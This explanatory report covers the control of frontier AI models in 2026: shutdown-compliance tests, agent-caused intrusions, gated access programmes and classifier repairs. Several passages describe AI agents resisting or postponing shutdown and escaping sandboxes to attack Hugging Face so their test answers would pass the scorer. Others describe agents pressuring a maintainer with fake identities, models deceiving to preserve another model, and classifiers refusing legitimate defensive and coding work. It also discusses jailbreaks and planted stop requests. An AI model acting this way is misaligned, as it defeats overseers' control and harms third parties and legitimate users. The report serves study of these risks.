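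*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest test, took recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what each model did next. It used 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, this came to 63,000 tests. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which showed whether the request came from the authorised operator.

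The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran the first two collections without signatures, and planted 32 stop requests per model inside files and query results that the agent read during its work. An agent should ignore a planted request, since anyone might have put it there. These are the results for Terminal-Bench:

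| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

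Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine request, but also most of the planted ones. A stranger who could put text in its context could probably stop it, so its compliance gave the operator little exclusive control. Fable 5 ignored almost all planted requests and, without signatures, nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. With signatures available, it complied with every genuine request on these tasks. This suggests that much apparent resistance is uncertainty about who is asking, which an operator can reduce by building in a way to check. The comparison is not exact, though, because the runs without signatures interrupted each combination of task and wording at one point instead of ten.

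Doubt about whether the request was genuine does not explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the failures came after the agent had asked for a check and learned that the request was genuine. These failures made up less than 1 percent of all SWE-chat tests, and some seem to come from confusion. In almost a fifth of the SWE-chat failures, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In others, the agent put the task first. Kimi K3 confirmed one scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because it had finished a fix but had not yet submitted it.

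An operator who looks only for open refusals would miss many failures. In the runs without signatures, 77 percent of the agents that failed to comply neither stopped nor registered a refusal or postponement, and most kept working.

Biyani and colleagues measured how agents replied to shutdown requests, not whether they actually shut down. The test software blocked any further commands, and an agent that chose "terminate" did not have to end a real process. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would have had a perfect score. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two other AI models, acting as judges, rated how likely the transcripts were to be evaluations, and gave the benchmark transcripts average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. The developer sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts from real use,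 so the developer-session results are probably the better guide to ordinary behaviour.

Results from other tests vary with the scenario. *The Law of Stop* cites a benchmark of realistic, benign situations in which resistance to shutdown was among the least frequent motives for misbehaviour, at roughly 16 percent, well below the rates in dilemmas designed to put models under pressure. Fortune (2026) describes a study from two University of California campuses in which researchers gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to preserve the other model, and the researchers reported deception and disabled shutdowns. A compliance figure therefore means little without a description of the test.

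### The Hugging Face intrusion

The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 began during an internal test at OpenAI. The company was running several models in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) to test them on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking problems. The models got around that isolation and reached the internet. OpenAI (2026) described the main model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. Its only users were a small number of OpenAI staff, according to a company report quoted by CyberScoop. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

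The models were trying to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident at OpenAI's request, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

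OpenAI was slow to notice that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models first ran commands on those servers on 11 July. Hugging Face found the intrusion, stopped it on its own machines and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, Forlini writes, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its models on 20 July. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

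In ISO/IEC's terms, OpenAI could give instructions but could not see the system's state. For eight days, nobody who could stop the models knew there was a reason to. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it began stopping the test runs and later quarantined the prototype's weights. Hugging Face had no power over the models, but its control over its own computers was enough to end the intrusion there.

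The prototype had about as few users as a model can have, so restricting who can use a model is not enough to contain it. This does not show that nothing could have contained the prototype, because OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for public products. It wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. When it later tested the effect of ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. An internal model can therefore be less controlled than a public one if the company relaxes its safeguards for the people it trusts most.

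Something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) a few days later, when it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

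These figures do not show how Mythos 5 behaves with ordinary users. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse classifiers. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the problem by permitted means. AISI also could not tell how far the agent thought the situation was fictional. Even so, AISI is about as trustworthy a user as a provider could choose, and a provider cannot tell from vetting a user what an agent will do on that user's behalf.

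### When safeguards block a defender

Hugging Face also had trouble with models that other companies controlled. Its staff wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done, and they first tried commercial models over the internet. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026).

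The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

It is hard to say whether the commercial models met the 2023 definition of controllability, because they did what their developer intended but not what their user intended. With GLM-5.2, the user had nearly complete control and the developer, Z.ai, had none. That suited Hugging Face, but an attacker can use the same weights, and Z.ai cannot see or stop what either of them does.

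Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that seems right. If a filter let through any request from someone who claimed to be a responder, attackers could get through by making the same claim. Providers would do better to identify defenders in advance and relax the safeguards for them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security users only after the attack. An organisation in an emergency cannot wait for a provider to check its credentials, so Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware. This is realistic for a company that hosts AI models, but much less so for a small hospital.

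### Measuring control

A provider's control over a model is usually a matter of degree, unless it has published the weights. OpenAI had the same formal power over its test runs on 12 July and 19 July, but it knew enough to use that power only on 19 July. It therefore makes more sense to specify who can do what, how quickly, and how often they fail. A provider might claim, for example, that its security staff can end any internal run within 30 minutes of the first unauthorised action in 99 cases out of 100. An outside tester could try to refute that, but could do little with the bare claim that a model is controllable.

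Calling a model controllable without naming who controls it often causes confusion. Throughout the Hugging Face intrusion, people at OpenAI could have switched off the models, but the people who had noticed the attack were at Hugging Face. A handover would have required each group to know about the other.

Response time should run from the start of the harmful behaviour, because counting from the alarm makes control look much faster than it is. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Since its incident, OpenAI has told staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would have made no difference in July until the alarm came on the 19th. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached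 Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so a different kind of misbehaviour might take longer to find.

How quickly someone has to respond depends on the danger. An attack on a company's network takes many steps, so a host that notices the early ones can prevent the later ones. With biological misuse, there may be no such chance to intervene. If a model gives someone the missing step in making a pathogen, the provider cannot take the answer back by closing the account, even though the harm may be months away. For biological misuse, a provider therefore has to rely more on refusing requests, and a fast way to stop an agent is less useful.

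Failure rates can also mislead. Biyani and colleagues tested agents one at a time, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another. One agent stopped because it recognised that the attack was unauthorised, then resumed after another agent told it to go ahead. If agents fail together, a failure rate of one in a thousand for single agents is a poor guide to how a thousand agents will behave when working side by side. An average can also hide the one situation in which failure would be disastrous. These are good reasons to publish a test's conditions and worst results along with the average. Describing a model simply as controllable or not would leave out even more than a failure rate does.

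Outsiders can check such figures only if the provider gives them access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic released the model to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. It had reportedly given access to similar organisations in the United States. The company's reasons are unclear, but the case shows that a provider with firm control of its model also decides who can test that control.

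## Who is given access, and on what terms

A provider that keeps a model on its own computers still has to decide who can use it. It usually checks who applicants are, has them agree to a contract about what they may do, and monitors whether they comply. Anthropic and OpenAI both control access this way for cybersecurity and biology, and both changed their processes during 2026.

### How a gate works

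One example is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, whose contract is public. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme began in February with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work. Both individuals and companies can apply. A company must identify itself, name a contact and explain what it wants the model for, and the person submitting the form must show government ID.

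OpenAI's terms tie approval to particular accounts, keys and users. Only staff who need the model may use it, and only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". For example, a customer may analyse malware or plan a simulated attack, but may not break into a live system without permission. Customers must not share or resell access without OpenAI's written consent, and must report any suspected misuse immediately.

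OpenAI can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund. If a customer's misuse leads somebody else to claim damages, the customer has to cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on liability don't apply. This liability gives an honest company a strong financial reason to supervise its staff, but it won't deter a criminal with a false identity. The identity check matters far more than the contract for stopping that kind of user. OpenAI does not expect the programme to prevent all misuse.

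After granting access, a provider needs records of how the customer uses the system. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing. For them, it is developing automated monitoring of records that stay on the customer's own systems, and until that is ready, it lets eligible security customers continue without storage. This exception weakens oversight because Anthropic has no records to review. But a company that searches its own software for flaws is in effect sending the provider a list of its weak points, so it has good reason not to want a copy kept elsewhere.

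Price can also limit access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after the free credits. At those prices, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one attempt at its simulated company network would cost $2,500 as input or $12,500 as output. Mythos 5.2, the current version, costs $8 and $40 per million, which lowers those totals to $800 and $4,000. Such sums would matter little to a bank but might deter a volunteer who maintains a free software library.

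### From a list of partners to an application form

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 outside partners: Apple, Cisco, the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The partners were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it learned.

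On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Allocating scarce places by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, but it puts small organisations last, however careful they are.

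In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had let vetted security staff use the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, each including a Mythos model. Glasswing members move to the highest tier. At higher tiers, the classifiers block less and customers have to prove more about their identity and security, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

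The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's programmes, including GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biological research.

| Programme and tier | Who can get it | Permitted work | A notable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams and individual researchers | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | No API keys, and logins that resist phishing, by 15 December 2026 |
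| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Stricter checks than for Defense Access |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Glasswing members and others that qualify | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure to test it, research on the most severe techniques | The strictest checks of the three |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified individuals and companies | Defensive and authorised security work | OpenAI can end access at its discretion |
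| OpenAI, government tier | Public bodies and contractors working for them | Defence of government systems and protected infrastructure | No general corporate security work |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Approved organisations | Reviewing literature, analysing data, planning experiments | Stricter monitoring than for Research |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | Frontier biological research | Internal use only, as with Discovery |

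The ban on API keys makes sense because anyone who copies a key can use it, while a login that requires a physical device is harder to pass on. With GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI monitors less thoroughly vetted customers more closely, even though they get the weaker model, so it treats vetting as a partial substitute for monitoring.

### One model in two versions

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and to Glasswing members as Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describes how they differ. When someone asks Fable 5 for help with certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, its safeguards pass the request to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. They do the same with requests that look like attempts at distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic lifted some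 of these safeguards for Mythos 5.

This lets a developer sell most of a model's abilities to everyone while restricting the dangerous ones. Ordinary users can lose little. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to the tasks where safeguards intervened. But an average is a poor guide to the effect on a virologist, half of whose questions might trigger the classifier. Anthropic admitted at launch that it was being deliberately cautious and that Fable 5 would divert some legitimate work.

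The weakness of the design is that the public model still has the dangerous abilities, and only the safeguards keep users from using them. A jailbreak of Fable therefore matters much more than a jailbreak of a model that cannot break into computers.

Rerouting also raises a question of honesty. At launch, Anthropic told users when Fable 5 had handed their request to the weaker model, except in cases of suspected distillation. AI researchers objected that this was misleading, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made those cases visible too, according to *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a US think tank. The objection was reasonable, because users who don't know which model answered can't tell whether a poor answer comes from the limits of the technology or from a filter.

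In August, Anthropic found a way to widen access without giving more people direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the greatest risk because a user can try to steer the model towards something harmful. A business can instead run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans the customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way. This is safer than direct access, but a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the method depends on making sure that customers scan only code they are responsible for.

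### Managed access in biology

OpenAI's *Request access* lists three principles for selecting organisations to use GPT-Rosalind. The organisation's research should have a clear public benefit. The organisation should have good internal oversight, including controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person responsible for safety. It should give the model only to people with an approved need for it. Laboratories at US universities have a separate route, described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, in which the head of the laboratory or another designated person applies. This route doesn't include the API, and a university email address doesn't entitle anyone to use the model under a colleague's approval.

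GPT-Rosalind is a hosted model from a large company. Many other biological AI tools are small, specialised programs, and their developers often work in universities, where journals and funders expect them to publish everything. For these developers, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four levels of risk. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, after interviews with people who build and fund such tools.

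| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one common gene-therapy virus | Such users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
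| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Such users with a specific project that requires it | Such users with a reason to need it |

An institutional email address may be enough to show that a user is identifiable and legitimate. To accept someone's reason for needing a tool, the developer would also check an identity document or hold a video call, and look for publications or other signs that the person belongs to the scientific community. To verify a specific project, it would ask for grant documents or talk to a colleague who knows the plans. Above the lowest level, API access to a tool requires only the checks needed to download a tool one level below, because the host can see what users do and keep the safeguards in place. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone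 can use a hosted version, while researchers with a non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

Checking users may matter more in biology than in cybersecurity. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filters suit biology badly because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do, and a truly novel threat won't resemble anything on a list of known threats. It proposes three tiers of checks modelled on the rules that require financial firms to know their customers. An identity check would still pass a legitimate scientist who turns malicious. OpenAI addresses this by requiring organisations to have controls on their own staff, but outsiders can hardly tell how well those controls work.

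Carter and Butchello found that smaller organisations worried about the cost of hosting, legal fees and the staff time needed to verify each user. They suggest that funders pay for shared platforms to do this work. Users would have to trust such a platform, and some interviewees doubted that foreign scientists would use one run by the US government. One said scientists might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

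### Where gates fail

A handful of people in a private online chat group began using Mythos Preview without authorisation on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

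The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, but it had used the model continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published its story about two weeks later. This suggests that Anthropic's monitoring had not detected these users, or at least had not led anyone to remove them. The approved partners do not seem to have been at fault. Access controls therefore have to cover everyone who can reach the model, including contractors who never applied for access.

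David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". Thousands of people probably had access across the 40 or so companies, and each new member would add more. He also concluded that China must already have the model, which is a guess. A foreign government would have more resources than an amateur group with a connection to a contractor, but the group's success doesn't prove that a government also got in.

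As far as anyone has reported, the group could use the hosted model but did not obtain its weights. This limited the damage, because Anthropic could cut off the group's access after discovering it.

Access checks can also reject the people they are meant to admit. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and then being told that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Support staff replied that they had no way to escalate the case. The researcher, who suspected a software bug, had been accepted into Anthropic's programme immediately. One complaint can't show how common such mistakes are, and neither company has to publish how many applicants it rejects.

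### Who is left out

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that large companies rely on. The first members of Glasswing included the Linux Foundation, and maintainers could apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme, but few maintainers have a security team that could meet strict requirements. Anthropic has mostly tried to help them without giving them Mythos directly. In August it set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects. In October it began offering such projects free, regular scans by its strongest models, according to Anthropic (2026). Somebody still has to check the findings and write the repairs, so a longer list of problems may be of little help to a volunteer with a few spare hours a week.

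Access has been less predictable for organisations outside the United States. The June expansion added members in more than 15 countries. Ten days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. According to the Korean summary, only some vetted US organisations could use its successor, Mythos 5.1, until October. A foreign hospital or power company that plans its defences around such a model risks losing access through no fault of its own.

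Regulators, particularly European ones, don't fit these access criteria well. OpenAI's government tier is for defending systems, not examining the model. Anthropic's priorities for expanding Glasswing are infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. A European regulator that wants to check a developer's claims about risk could at best argue that it is a safety tester. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act helps a little. Companies that sign it commit to giving the teams evaluating their models adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. But that provision applies to evaluations the companies must arrange themselves, and it doesn't give regulators access to the models.

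### What outside evaluators need

An evaluator has different needs from a defender. If it tests the public version of a model, it may measure the classifier and learn little about what the model could do for somebody who got past it. It therefore needs a version with as few safeguards as possible, early enough for its findings to affect the release. Researchers who study how models behave may also want to retrain the model, inspect its internal calculations or write the beginning of its answer, none of which an ordinary customer can do.

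Some evaluators get less restricted access than others. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release using a version without the usual restrictions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, could use Anthropic's Fable only with the strict classifiers that block some AI research. The cyber and biology programmes are not designed for that kind of work, so an evaluator depends on a private arrangement with the company it is evaluating and may be reluctant to complain publicly about the terms.

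Government testers also depend on developers' goodwill. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted defenders, to AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to SecurityBrief UK. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The UK government pointed to that test when ITPro asked about Anthropic's reported decision not to give AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, and said that AISI and Anthropic still worked closely together. British officials had reportedly been more worried in private, and saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. Whatever Anthropic's reason, its decision meant that only organisations in one country could check the model before its first customers had it.

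### Power over the gate

These decisions have given Anthropic and OpenAI a good deal of influence over cybersecurity, an industry they don't belong to. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Access is worth money because a security firm with the model may be able to find flaws and build products that its competitors can't match. Axios also noted that selective access lets the companies earn revenue from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

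The Stimson Center's essay extends the complaint to governments. It argues that gated releases and export controls let a few companies and US agencies decide who benefits from AI, and that officials could use the same controls to punish a company they disliked. Countries that fear being cut off may turn to Chinese models. The essay also warns that restricting access diverts effort from repairing vulnerable systems. It concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, but argues that this sets a dangerous precedent for companies with worse intentions.

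Anthropic answers that access can start narrow and widen as safeguards improve, and its record over six months supports this. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks, the public got access to Fable 5 a week later, and by October individual researchers could apply for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and Glasswing's roughly 200 members are at most one in a thousand of those. Each new model can also restart the process. For the first five weeks, only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1.

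Widening access does more to answer the complaint that too few have it than the complaint about Anthropic's power over who gets it. Anthropic decided when to widen access and to whom, partly in consultation with the US government, and nobody else had a right to be heard. It can also withdraw that access. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run such large security projects in the medium term. Such a body would address the complaint about power more directly than adding members would, provided it could overrule the company.

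### Published criteria and appeals

OpenAI publishes its principles for choosing who gets access to GPT-Rosalind, and Anthropic describes the work that each of its tiers covers. But applicants can't tell how much evidence is enough or which shortcoming would lead to a refusal. For example, a small laboratory with a safety officer but no expensive security software can't tell whether to apply, invest in security first or give up.

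Carter and Butchello point out that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. More precise criteria would help these newer and poorer applicants most. Carter and Butchello call for criteria that are "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied", with enough flexibility for legitimate users in unusual circumstances. One person they interviewed wanted a human involved in the decision rather than automated checks alone. Flexibility makes consistency harder, because a reviewer who can make an exception for a promising laboratory in Nairobi can also use that discretion to favour a friend.

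A right of appeal would limit that problem if the provider had to give a reason for each refusal and someone other than the original reviewer had to reconsider it. At present, a rejected applicant for GPT-Rosalind can follow the instructions in the decision notice, contact customer support or apply again. OpenAI's cyber contract lets it suspend a customer at its own discretion and sets out no procedure for contesting the decision. Under a fair process, a provider could still suspend an account at the first sign of an attack, then hear the customer's side within a few days. A prompt hearing matters a great deal to a customer that is defending its network.

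Criminals can use published access criteria to prepare a convincing application. A provider could reduce this risk by publishing its requirements but keeping secret how it detects forged documents and suspicious behaviour. It could also publish how many applicants it accepts and refuses, by country and size of organisation. These figures would be of almost no use to an attacker, but outsiders could use them to check whether small and foreign applicants fare worse than large American ones.

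## Withdrawing and repairing a public model: Fable 5 in June 2026

A provider that hosts a model can suspend one customer or withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all users on 12 June 2026, three days after launching it, because the US government had barred foreigners from using it. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with an improved safeguard.

### The launch and the Amazon report

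Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has classifiers that pass risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on these safeguards. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours trying to break them for a reward without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Another outside tester asked for help with attacks, sometimes using publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 never complied.

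However, AISI had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic wrote that completely preventing such jailbreaks was probably impossible. It hoped to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it could detect an attacker before anyone used them widely.

By 12 June, the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

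### A rule about foreign nationals

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. In it, the Commerce Department used export controls, which usually restrict the sale of goods and technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). It did not affect Anthropic's less powerful models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls this way.

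The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online service may have a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses, for example, would have shut out an American on holiday in Paris, whom the order did not bar, and let in a French student in Boston, whom it did. If another company had built Fable 5 into its own product, Anthropic might not have known who the final user was. Letting even one foreigner through could have broken the law, so Anthropic shut out everyone.

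Mythos 5 had far fewer users than Fable 5, and Anthropic had already vetted them. This is probably why it came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, the government approved its return to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

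### The new classifier

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99 percent of the time. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both "extraordinarily strong". The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so it had little reason to favour the company.

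The 99 percent figure describes one technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to catch. Another technique might work far more often, and the figure does not show how many others exist. An attacker can also try the same technique repeatedly. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, and each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The real risk is probably lower, because a long run of blocked requests can give an attacker away. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

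Finding unknown techniques requires skilled people to look for them. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also hired outside testers for the next version, Fable 5.1. One firm, Trajectory Labs, tested it for about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the firm found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. This result is more reassuring than the 99 percent figure, although a government or a rich criminal group could keep trying for much longer than 74 hours.

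### Blocking misuse and flagging harmless requests

The repair made Fable 5 worse for some honest users because the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged the increase but did not say how large it was.

Any classifier involves this trade-off. It estimates how suspicious a request looks, and the developer sets the level at which requests are blocked. A stricter setting stops more attackers but also more innocent people. Since attackers are rare, even a small error rate affects far more innocent requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 requests in a million come from attackers, and a classifier catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everything else. It will block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for every harmful one.

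In cybersecurity, the same request can also be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. After the relaunch, Anthropic published the four categories it trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish. Work is "dual use" if it helps both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
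| High-risk dual use | Simulated attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow in general, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, writing secure code, investigating an attack | Allow, and treat any block as a likely error |

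Anthropic deliberately blocks much of the low-risk work as what it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then reaches requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic says Amazon's technique got no further. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but security professionals were much more likely to notice them. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, SC Media reported. Anthropic lists secure coding as benign, so this was an error by its own standards. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic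 representative, told Fortune (2026) that the company had expected some harmless requests to trigger the safeguards but wanted to make the model available safely as soon as it could.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with even broader restrictions on biology, blocking almost all questions because it can be very hard to tell medical research from weapons research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which in August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could then answer many more everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results, but it still redirected questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

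Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. The early release was clearly better for most customers. Biologists lost little, since they could still use Anthropic's older models, but they had to wait for the improvement that programmers got in June.

### Safeguards on later versions

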